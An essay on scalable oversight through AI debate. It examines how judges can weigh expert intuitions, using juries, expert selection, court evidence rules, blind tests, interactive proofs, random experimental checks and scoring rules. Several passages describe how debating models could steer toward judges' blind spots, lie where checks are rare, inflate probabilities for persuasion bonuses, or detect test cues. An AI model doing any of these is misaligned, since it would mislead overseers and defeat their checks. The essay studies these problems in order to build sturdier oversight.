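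Irving considers errors of this kind in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Alice defends a claim, and Bob may replace the human answers to any set of questions that makes up at most ε of the total with whatever answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in any such set.

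Questions about kinks in loss curves are probably rare enough to fit within Bob's allowance. If Alice defends "keep", he can change "harmless" to "harmful", and if she defends "drop", he can change "harmful" to "harmless", so she has to find an argument that does not depend on the kink. The rule would therefore protect the laboratory when a layperson answers wrongly, but it would also discard a specialist's correct answer.

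How often people are wrong also depends on which questions they are asked. Suppose people answer 100,000 everyday research questions and get 1,000 wrong, an error rate of 1%, but those 1,000 include all 500 questions about kinks. Debaters who learn about this weakness will steer debates towards kinks whenever that helps them win, and people could then be wrong about most of the questions they receive. A laboratory can see which questions trained debaters ask, but it may not know how often people answer them correctly.

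In the post's comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare people's usual answers with those of larger, more expert teams that had more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The comparison could reveal mistakes that experts know how to correct, but raising ε would only show how cautious the laboratory could be without halting useful progress.

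Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, also expects debaters to steer towards a judge's blind spots. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy. A jury helps if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but it can make a shared bias worse. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes a theoretical case for diverse juries. Carro and colleagues' own human panels were most accurate when votes were weighted by confidence.

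The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sets out how debate might justify trusting an AI system that does alignment research inside a company and is not extremely superhuman. The sketch depends on good human input. It assumes that a few mistakes are acceptable in this setting and that training continues while the system is in use. This seems reasonable for scattered mistakes. But if human judges always call a certain kind of kink harmless, further training will reinforce the mistake, and it will recur in every project where such a kink appears.

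### What one expert adds, and what three add

If the judge puts the question about the kink to a specialist with no stake in the debate, the proof that the judge can learn nothing no longer applies, because the specialist's answer depends on whether the kink is harmful. The specialist should examine the curves before reading what Alice and Bob wrote about them, or the debaters could influence the answer.

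The odds are still 1.5 to 1 in favour of "keep", so the specialist must be right more than 60% of the time for "drop" to change the verdict. If the specialist is right 70% of the time about both harmful and harmless kinks, the odds for "keep" after hearing "drop" are

1.5 × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.64,

which is a probability of about 39%. The judge should now choose "drop". Over many such cases, a judge who follows the specialist will be right 70% of the time instead of 60%.

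Training could benefit even from a specialist below the 60% threshold. Suppose the specialist is right 55% of the time and the verdict always follows the specialist's answer. A system that can read the kink then wins 55% of the time with the true answer and 45% with the false one, so training rewards giving the true answer. This works only if the system cannot predict the specialist's mistakes. If the specialist always misses harmful kinks late in training, a system that can detect this pattern will learn to call those kinks harmless.

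Asking more specialists can help. If three are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%.

The judge should ask how many experts voted for each side. If all three say "drop", the probability of "keep" falls to about 31%. If two say "drop" and one says "keep", the opposing votes cancel out, and the remaining vote for "drop", with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, leaves "keep" at exactly 50%.

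This is a small example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, their majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 101 independent specialists who are each right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, points out that larger groups also disagree more visibly. Three such specialists will split in 72% of cases even though nothing has gone wrong, so a laboratory that took every split vote as a sign of incompetence would discard a useful panel.

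Specialists who trained together are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose 60% of kinks are of a familiar type, which each specialist reads correctly 90% of the time. The rest are of a misleading type, which each reads correctly only 15% of the time. Each specialist is still right 60% of the time overall:

| | One specialist | Majority of three | Majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
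| Familiar kinks | 90% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| Misleading kinks | 15% | 6% | nearly 0% |
| All kinks | 60% | 61% | about 60% |

The panel becomes more reliable on the familiar kinks but less reliable on the misleading ones, so a jury can amplify a shared bias. Debaters who know which kinks are misleading will bring those to the panel. When specialists' errors are correlated, the panel can be less accurate than its members. If all three specialists are right in 40% of cases and exactly one is right in the other 60%, each can be right 60% of the time while the majority is right only 40% of the time.

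*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, includes a formula for the effect of correlation. Averaging the errors of *K* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ reduces the variance as much as averaging

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. If ρ is 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than two. It would be more useful to ask a few people who learned to read loss curves in different places than to ask a whole department.

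### How a layperson chooses an expert

The judge still has to know whom to ask. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, identifies five sources of evidence that the novice could use:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. whether other experts agree with them
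3. what people who can assess their expertise think of them, including through degrees and other credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their past track records

A debate already gives the judge both sides' arguments, and Goldman allows that a novice who cannot follow them may still notice which expert can answer the other's objections. But he is wary of relying on fluency, because a good debater or a well-coached witness can sound better informed than a real expert. Training by debate would tend to make both debaters fluent in this way.

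Other experts' agreement counts for less if they would have agreed even if the claim were false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, like Bob's statement that the kink is harmful. Researchers who learned from the same supervisor are a milder case.

Credentials depend on someone else being able to recognise the skill. A doctorate in machine learning is at best indirect evidence that its holder can read this kind of kink, and the best reader in the laboratory may be an engineer without a doctorate. Colleagues might know how well someone reads them, but the judge would then need to know which colleagues to trust.

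The judge cannot use the debaters' interests to choose between Alice and Bob, since both are rewarded for winning. But those interests are a good reason to prefer an outside specialist to either debater, unless the specialist invented the new training method or a rival to it.

Track records are more promising, because a novice can sometimes verify a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. Most people cannot calculate when the next solar eclipse will occur, but they can see whether it happens on the day an astronomer predicted. A judge could similarly check whether a specialist's earlier predictions about kinks had come true.

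*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about choosing between conflicting experts. It accepts that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves, because they lack the experts' training, but denies that they can reliably reach a better justified judgement by assessing the experts instead. This is a serious problem for a member of the public reading about a scientific dispute. A laboratory is better placed, because it can choose its experts in advance and give them test cases.

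### Testimony from experience in court

In American federal courts, a trial judge with no scientific training may have to decide whether a jury can hear an expert. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals he was exposed to at work. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The trial judge excluded the testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision, holding that a court need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word.

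*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) is closer to the case of the kink. After a fatal blowout, an experienced tyre analyst examined the tyre by sight and touch and concluded that it had been defective because it showed too few signs of misuse. The Supreme Court ruled that trial judges must check the reliability of expert testimony whether it rests on science or experience, and it upheld the exclusion of his opinion. One reason for doubt was that he could not tell whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000.

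A debate judge could use this technique too. If a specialist claims to see from a curve that a gain will vanish, the judge could ask what else the specialist can tell from the curve, such as whether the learning rate changed shortly before the kink, and check the answer in the logs. A wrong answer would be a reason to doubt the claim, but a right answer would be weaker evidence for it, because someone can know a lot about learning rates and still misread kinks.

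Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The committee that revised it in 2000 wrote in its notes that witnesses who rely mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how they have applied it reliably to the facts. A specialist in loss curves could describe years of watching training runs succeed and fail, but could not fully explain how that experience leads to a verdict of "harmful". If the specialist could explain it fully, a debater could give the same explanation and the judge would not need the expert. A strict reading of the notes would therefore exclude many tacit judgements, whether or not they were right.

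In *Kumho*, the Supreme Court left some room for such skills. It gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff, and suggested asking whether others in the field would accept the tester's preparation. Answering that question would not require the tester to describe how two odours differ.

A court can exclude an expert's opinion without finding it false. The side that wanted to use the opinion then has less evidence, and may lose if it has the burden of proof. So the rule is partly a choice of default, like those a debate's designer can make. It also reflects American trial practice, in which lawyers usually choose and pay the experts. A laboratory that appoints its own specialist and pays the same whatever the answer has less reason to insist on an explanation.

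### When the minority knows it is a minority

The judge may know that some of the laboratory's staff can read the kink but not which ones. In a majority vote, the rest of the staff would outvote them. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy suggest a remedy in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the average prediction.

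They illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect others to say the same. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to say yes. Almost everyone therefore predicts few "no" votes, and "no" gets more votes than predicted.

Applied to the kink, suppose that 30% of the staff say "drop" when a kink is harmful and 5% say so when it is harmless. Everyone has a rough idea of these figures and starts with a 60% belief that the kink is harmless. People who see something wrong with the curve become 80% confident that it is harmful, so they predict that 25% of the staff will say "drop". People who see nothing wrong are 67% confident that it is harmless, and they predict about 13%. The results are:

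| | Kink is harmful | Kink is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share saying "drop" | 30% | 5% |
| Average predicted share | 17% | 14% |

"Drop" is surprisingly popular only when the kink is harmful. The majority says "keep" either way, and weighting votes by confidence does not change that, because the larger group is also fairly confident. The method works because nobody is certain whether the kink is harmful. Each person therefore predicts a "drop" share between 5%, the share when the kink is harmless, and 30%, the share when it is harmful. The actual share is then above the average prediction if the kink is harmful and below it if the kink is harmless. The judge does not need to know the 5% or 30% figures, only the staff's votes and predictions.

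Prelec and colleagues found that the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting in tests that included questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Most of those questions have answers that some people know or have trained to recognise. It is less clear how well the method would work for predictions about research, where even the best-informed people may be guessing.

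The predictions also have to be reasonably good. Suppose a fifth of the staff distrust every new method and their colleagues think only a tenth do. "Drop" will then be surprisingly popular even when the kink is harmless. Small panels are also a problem, because with three people a single vote moves the result by 33 percentage points. Anyone who wants "drop" to win can predict that nobody will choose it, which lowers the average prediction. A laboratory could discourage this by paying people for accurate predictions.

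### When no human has the skill

An AI system might learn to read kinks that no person can. The theory of doubly-efficient debate does not cover this case, because it assumes that people could verify the whole argument with enough time and care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the possibility in their conclusion that powerful systems will do computations that people could not check through any argument of manageable length.

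None of the methods for finding and combining human experts would help. If the same share of people say "drop" whether or not the kink is harmful, neither a majority vote nor the surprisingly popular answer can show whether it is harmful.

The laboratory could instead ask a panel of AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems' mistakes may be more correlated than people's, because the systems share weights, data and training methods. In *SLMJury*, the best three-model panel judged answers correctly 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. The single model's accuracy left limited room for improvement, but a panel of independent judges of similar quality should have gained much more than 0.06 percentage points.

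Models from different companies may also share blind spots. Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. Together, the eight reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers had found. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. These figures measure agreement with people, so a model would get no credit for noticing something real that every human reviewer had missed.

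The same difficulty would arise with the kink in the curve. If one AI system disagreed with every human specialist and with the other AI systems, it might be the only one that could read the curve correctly, or it might be wrong. The judge could not find out by asking more specialists or AI systems, but could compare the system's earlier predictions with what happened to the full-sized models.

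## Testing the skill or the outcome instead of the reasoning

Besides looking at past predictions, a judge can check a skill with a blind test. Muriel Bristol, who studied algae, claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. In 1935, the statistician Ronald Fisher described how to test such a claim. The taster gets eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to pick the four with the milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who cannot taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance, about 1.4%, of getting them all right. Even one mistake would make the result weak evidence of skill, because someone guessing gets at least three of the four right about 24% of the time.

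By one account, Bristol identified all eight cups. Fisher could test her without tasting anything himself or having her explain what the milk does to the taste. The tester only has to know the right answers, hide them from the taster and put the cups in random order.

### Telling two graphs apart

Computer scientists have made this kind of test into a form of proof. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are essentially the same if relabelling the points of one produces the other. It is easy to prove that two graphs are the same by giving the relabelling, but nobody knows a short written proof that works whenever two graphs differ. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, describe a way for a powerful prover to convince a weak judge that they do:

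1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover says which graph it came from.
3. The judge compares this answer with the coin toss.

If the graphs differ, the prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly *m* times in a row is 2⁻ᵐ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds. A long run of correct answers therefore makes the judge almost certain that the graphs differ, even if the judge doesn't know how to compare them.

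As Bun (2023) explains in *Arthur-Merlin Proofs*, this version seems to depend on the judge keeping the coin toss secret, though a more elaborate one works with tosses the prover can see. A test of human expertise, however, must keep the outcomes secret, because Bob's score is worthless if he finds out what happened to the runs in his test.

Being able to tell the two graphs apart proves the claim in dispute, but being able to spot the kink in the loss curve does not. Suppose the judge rescales the curve and mixes it with ordinary ones, and Bob finds it every time. The judge then knows that the kink looks unusual to Bob, but not that it is harmful. To test for harm, the judge needs curves from old runs with known outcomes.

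### How much a passed check is worth

In the graph protocol, neither an honest prover nor the judge makes mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for mistakes by both. In its protocol, a language model defends a claim and a person checks details one at a time. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass.

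Suppose a false claim has at most a chance *f* of passing a check that the person carries out correctly, and the person does so with probability at least *c*. The false claim then passes with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *f*).

The person multiplies these bounds together, one for each passed check, and accepts the claim once the product is at or below a chosen error level, such as 5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps the chance of ever accepting a false claim at or below that level, however the model adapts its answers.

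A true claim also has to pass every check. If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least *a* each time, a true claim passes *n* checks with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. Extra checks therefore give more protection against false claims but also more chances to reject a true one. In one of their numerical examples, any review of 2 to 11 checks keeps false acceptances to at most 10% and false rejections to at most 20%. With a twelfth check, they can no longer guarantee the 20% limit on false rejections.

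These guarantees hold only if each check that counts as evidence has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. Suppose the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which means it meets 100 separate requirements. If the organiser picks one requirement at random and compares it with the records, a faulty schedule fails at least 1 time in 100, so a single pass is weak evidence. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, reaching the 5% error level takes more than 300 passed checks, and the guaranteed chance that a sound schedule passes them all is practically zero.

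The organiser may also check anything suspicious, as long as a fixed share of the checks remains random. The guarantee depends on the random checks because only they have a known chance of finding a conflict.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model questioned another freely, without checks of this kind. On a set of difficult science questions, the questioner, Haiku 4.5, accepted 67% of Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers without change, and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder set, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. The questioner may have known too little about the harder questions. A human judge who can question a debater but cannot tell a good reply from a bad one would have the same problem.

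The claim that the kink is harmful does not come with a list of requirements, at least one of which must fail if the claim is false. Bob's first three steps would pass whether the kink was harmful or not. "Bob can read kinks" is a better claim to test, because someone who is only guessing gets each archived case wrong half the time. But Bob will get some wrong too, and a rule that rejects him at his first mistake is very hard on genuine skill:

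| Cases, all of which must be right | Guesser passes | Reader who is right 70% of the time passes | Reader who is right 90% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 3% | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 35% |

It makes more sense to count how many Bob gets right.

### Twenty old training runs

Suppose the laboratory gives Bob the logs and loss curves of 20 archived runs with kinks, without saying which gains survived at full size, and he gets 15 right. Someone tossing a coin for each answer would do at least this well with probability

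(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 2.1%,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right.

Bob is therefore probably not guessing. But he has to be right more than 60% of the time to change the verdict, and someone who is right exactly 60% of the time would score 15 or more in about one test out of eight. Many skilled people would also fail the test, because a reader who is right 70% of the time reaches 15 only 42% of the time. With 100 runs and a pass mark of 61, that reader would pass about 98% of the time and a guesser less than 2%. If the laboratory gives the 20-run test to 50 people who are all guessing, it should expect one of them to score at least 15, so anyone who passes should take a second test on new cases.

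A test like this can detect a skill that comes without reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on results alone, its forecasting accuracy rose from 51% to 77% on their full set of 1,585 pairs of methods. When they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored about 48%. They suspect the reasoning was too poor to learn from because it came from a model that did no better than chance. A judge who trusted only the version that gave reasons would have chosen the worse forecaster.

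The results must be hidden from models as well as people, but models may have read about them in training. Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one method in each test pair was newer than the model's training data. They also checked for shortcuts by adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods, and the trained model's accuracy held up. Good test cases can be expensive to write. Sehwag and colleagues' 405 questions about recent experiments took 7,380 hours of expert work, about 18 hours each, and cost $336,000. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* avoids this expense by using public leaderboards, which supplied 11,488 pairs of ideas with objective results. A model is less likely to have seen a laboratory's unpublished archive, but the archive would be much smaller.

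### Choosing cases where the plausible answer was wrong

Bob's score of 15 out of 20 could still be worthless, because if "keep" was the right answer in 15 of the 20 cases, anyone who always said "keep" would get the same score. The judge already leans towards "keep" and needs to know how Bob does when "keep" is wrong. So the important cases are those where the method looked promising to a layperson and the gain later vanished.

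A test made up only of such cases would have the opposite flaw, because anyone who knew how the laboratory had chosen them could be right every time by saying "drop". The laboratory should mix them with cases that looked equally promising and turned out well. If it tosses a coin to choose which kind comes next, always saying "keep" or always saying "drop" will be no better than guessing.

The laboratory should report results for harmful and harmless kinks separately. Suppose Bob says "drop" for 70% of the harmful kinks and 20% of the harmless ones. His "drop" would have a likelihood ratio of 3.5, which would lower the chance that "keep" is right from 60% to 30%. On a test with only ten cases of each kind, both percentages would be rough estimates.

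Enough of these cases may be difficult to find. In Wen and colleagues' study, mathematical complexity often misled the specialists but not the trained model. A laboratory would first have to find out what makes a bad training method look good to its own judges, perhaps by asking them to guess the outcomes of old runs.

### What a high score leaves open

Alice and Bob may well be copies of one model. If that model reads 90% of archived kinks correctly, both copies can probably read the disputed one, yet one calls it harmless and the other harmful. The judge cannot tell from their shared score which of them is reporting what it sees. If both care only about winning, the judge still learns nothing from what they say, by the argument about the same game in two worlds.

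Testing two different debaters would not solve this. If Bob scores 90% and Alice 50%, Bob is the better reader, but he may be defending a side he believes is wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their protocol, which does not draw out what a model knows but does not report.

The laboratory could instead hide the disputed curve among 20 others, as Bob could when questioning copies of Alice. It would give the test to a third copy that has no side in the debate. The laboratory knows the outcomes of the other 20 curves and rewards the copy for getting those right. If the copy cannot tell which curve is disputed, it cannot give a false answer for that curve alone. Its answer then reflects the skill the test has measured, and the judge does not need either debater's opinion.

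This fails if something reveals which curve is the disputed one. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A recent date or the name of the new method in a log could similarly identify the disputed curve. The archive may also contain no kinks like the disputed one, in which case a good score on familiar kinks is weaker evidence about it.

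### Settling a random share by experiment

The laboratory might also run the experiment. It cannot do this for every dispute, but it can do it for a few that it picks at random after the debaters have committed themselves. Let *q* be the share of disputed steps it tests. A debater who makes a false claim gains *G* if there is no test and loses *L* if there is one. On average, lying does not pay if

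*qL* > (1 − *q*)*G*.

If the laboratory tests 5% of disputed steps and a successful lie is worth 1, then *L* must be more than 0.95/0.05 = 19. These payoffs depend on the truth, so Alice and Bob now play a different game when the kink is harmful than when it is not.

The condition assumes that a debater who doesn't lie gains and loses nothing. In a debate, however, conceding that the other side is right usually means losing. If the debater loses 1 by conceding, lying becomes unattractive only when *L* exceeds 39. The debater must also be free to concede. A system that has to defend "keep" whatever it believes will sometimes incur the penalty and cannot avoid it by being honest.

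It also assumes that the debater knows the claim is false. With an intuition, the debater is more likely to be unsure. Write *r* for the probability it gives to its own claim, and suppose it still gains 1 if a test confirms the claim. Its average gain from making the claim is

(1 − *q*) + *q*[*r* − (1 − *r*)*L*].

When *q* is 5% and *L* is 20, this is positive for any *r* above about 5%, so the penalty deters only claims the debater is almost certain are false. If *L* is 100, the debater expects to gain from a claim only when more than 80% sure of it. Bob would then keep quiet about a kink he was 75% sure was harmful, even though an honest report from a reader with that accuracy would have changed the verdict.

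A simpler scheme rewards a disputed step only if the laboratory tests it. *G* is then 0, so any penalty makes lying unprofitable. But if the laboratory tests 5% of 1,000 disputed steps, it can train on only 50 of them.

A laboratory must also choose which steps to test at random within every type of dispute. If it tests 10% of disputes about small runs and none about full-sized ones, it may test 5% on average, but a debater can lie about full-sized runs with no risk. The same problem arises if the laboratory sees results only for the methods it keeps. Debaters would learn that "drop" is the safer claim unless the laboratory sometimes tested methods it had decided to reject.

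Small experiments cost little. Jaffe and Sherburn price an hour on the processor in their study at $2.50, so 40 hours cost $100. A laboratory could afford to settle most disputes of that size. A full-sized run may occupy much of its hardware for months, and the laboratory may have replaced the model that made the claim by the time the result arrives. The result can still help train a later model, but only if the laboratory has recorded what each debater said and what it had seen.

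A single experiment can also give a misleading result. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. To find out how much of the error was unavoidable, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds. On their scale, a forecaster who always repeated the previous score had an average error of 0.61, and even a perfect forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.21. A heavy penalty based on one run would therefore sometimes fall on a debater who had read the evidence correctly. Repeating the run would help but would multiply the cost.

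### Asking for a probability

Instead of making Bob call the kink harmful or harmless, the laboratory could ask how likely it is to be harmful and score his answer once the result is in. One common rule charges him the square of the difference between his stated probability *s* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the kink was harmful and 0 if it was not. If he really believes the probability is *r*, he expects to pay

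*r*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *r*)*s*² = (*s* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

Only the first term depends on what he says, and it is smallest when *s* equals *r*. If Bob is 80% sure that the kink is harmful, his expected penalty is 0.16 for saying 80%, 0.20 for saying 100% and 0.25 for saying 50%. He therefore does best to say what he believes, even when he is unsure. Here that means predicting what will happen to the full-sized model, whereas in prover-estimator debate he did best to predict how a human would judge the last claim.

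Random testing works with this rule too. If the laboratory scores only 5% of the answers, Bob's average payment shrinks, but honesty is still his best policy as long as his answer doesn't affect its chance of being scored.

A reward for winning the debate can undo this. Suppose the laboratory tests a share *q* of the claims, and Bob also receives *b* times his stated probability because a higher number is more likely to sway the judge. His best answer is now

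*s* = *r* + *b*/(2*q*).

With *q* at 5%, a bonus of only 0.02 makes him say 80% when he believes 60%. A small reward for persuasion distorts the answers more when the laboratory tests claims less often. The laboratory should ideally collect these probabilities from systems that gain nothing from the verdict.

A scoring rule rewards honesty but does not make anyone a good forecaster. The language models in Sehwag and colleagues' study, for instance, could not identify which of their predictions were reliable. Jaffe and Sherburn report more encouraging results. On their small machine-learning experiments, models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and perfect forecasting.

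Good forecasts could reduce the delay. A laboratory could train a forecaster on its archive, reward a debater as soon as an argument moves the forecast, and correct the reward when the result arrives. If Bob pointed out the kink and the forecast for "keep" fell from 60% to 20%, he would receive credit immediately. But if the forecaster had blind spots, debaters would learn to exploit them between tests, much as they would with a human judge.

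### When there is no result to wait for

Science often makes progress without new experimental results, and philosophy makes progress almost entirely without them. Rewarding outcomes also encourages discovery more than explanation. A company that finds a better way to train models can profit from it without telling anyone. Likewise, rewarding a system only for correct choices between "keep" and "drop" gives it no incentive to share other information about loss curves, even if that information would help the laboratory make its next decision.

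Waiting for the outcome can sometimes be dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science usually survives poor judgement because later work exposes the mistakes. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They argue that research on aligning very capable AI systems lacks such feedback in a safe form. If researchers wrongly conclude that a system is safe, their laboratory may release it before anyone discovers the error, which could be catastrophic.

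Random testing cannot help decide whether a system is safe to release, because to settle 5% of these disputes, the laboratory would have to release some of the systems whose safety was in dispute. A penalty is also a weak deterrent if the harm it is meant to prevent could leave nobody able to impose it.

The laboratory can test related predictions that are safe to check. It might train a model to forecast the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that the model learns what makes models behave honestly. Bowkis and colleagues warn that such training is no better than the tests, because a model that perfectly forecasts the results of unreliable tests may still be wrong about honesty. They also suggest studying completed research that is newer than a model's training data. This would provide difficult judgements with known answers, but someone would still have to decide whether skill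 at those carries over to judging the safety of a more capable system.

Some evidence suggests that research is harder for models when they lack a clear measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring method from four of their tasks and gave two models only a loose description of the goal. Relative to experts who had the scoring method, the models were at most about half as efficient as usual. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. Both models made up their own tests in almost every run. The older one usually took the examples from its own training data, and the results were often a poor guide to its final score. Alignment researchers also have to invent their own measures, but they may never see a final score that shows how good those measures were.

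### What this leaves for aesthetic fit

Researchers can score the claim "This theory is too ugly to be true" like any other prediction once an experiment has tested the theory. No experiment can test a judgement that a line belongs in a poem or that one proof is more natural than another, which is why Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work and contested judgements from their guarantees.

A blind test can still show that a critic perceives something. The critic might see 20 pairs of lines from a poet's unpublished drafts and say which line in each pair the poet kept. The critic would be as unlikely as Bob to get 15 right by guessing, and the judge could count the correct answers without an ear for poetry. The result would show that the critic understands this poet's taste, though the poet may sometimes have kept the worse line.

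When the standard is agreement among trained people, the laboratory can treat their verdict as the outcome. It could send a random 5% of aesthetic disputes to a panel whose members judge separately, and ask each debater beforehand to forecast what share of the panel will prefer the first version. If the panel is likely to split evenly, the best forecast is 50%, so a debater can do well by saying that the panel won't agree. Forcing the debaters to defend opposite answers would hide that disagreement.

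This scheme rewards predicting what the panel will like. A critic who heard something in the line that most of the panel missed would have to predict the panel's mistake to score well. The judge would learn what trained readers prefer, but not what this critic had noticed.
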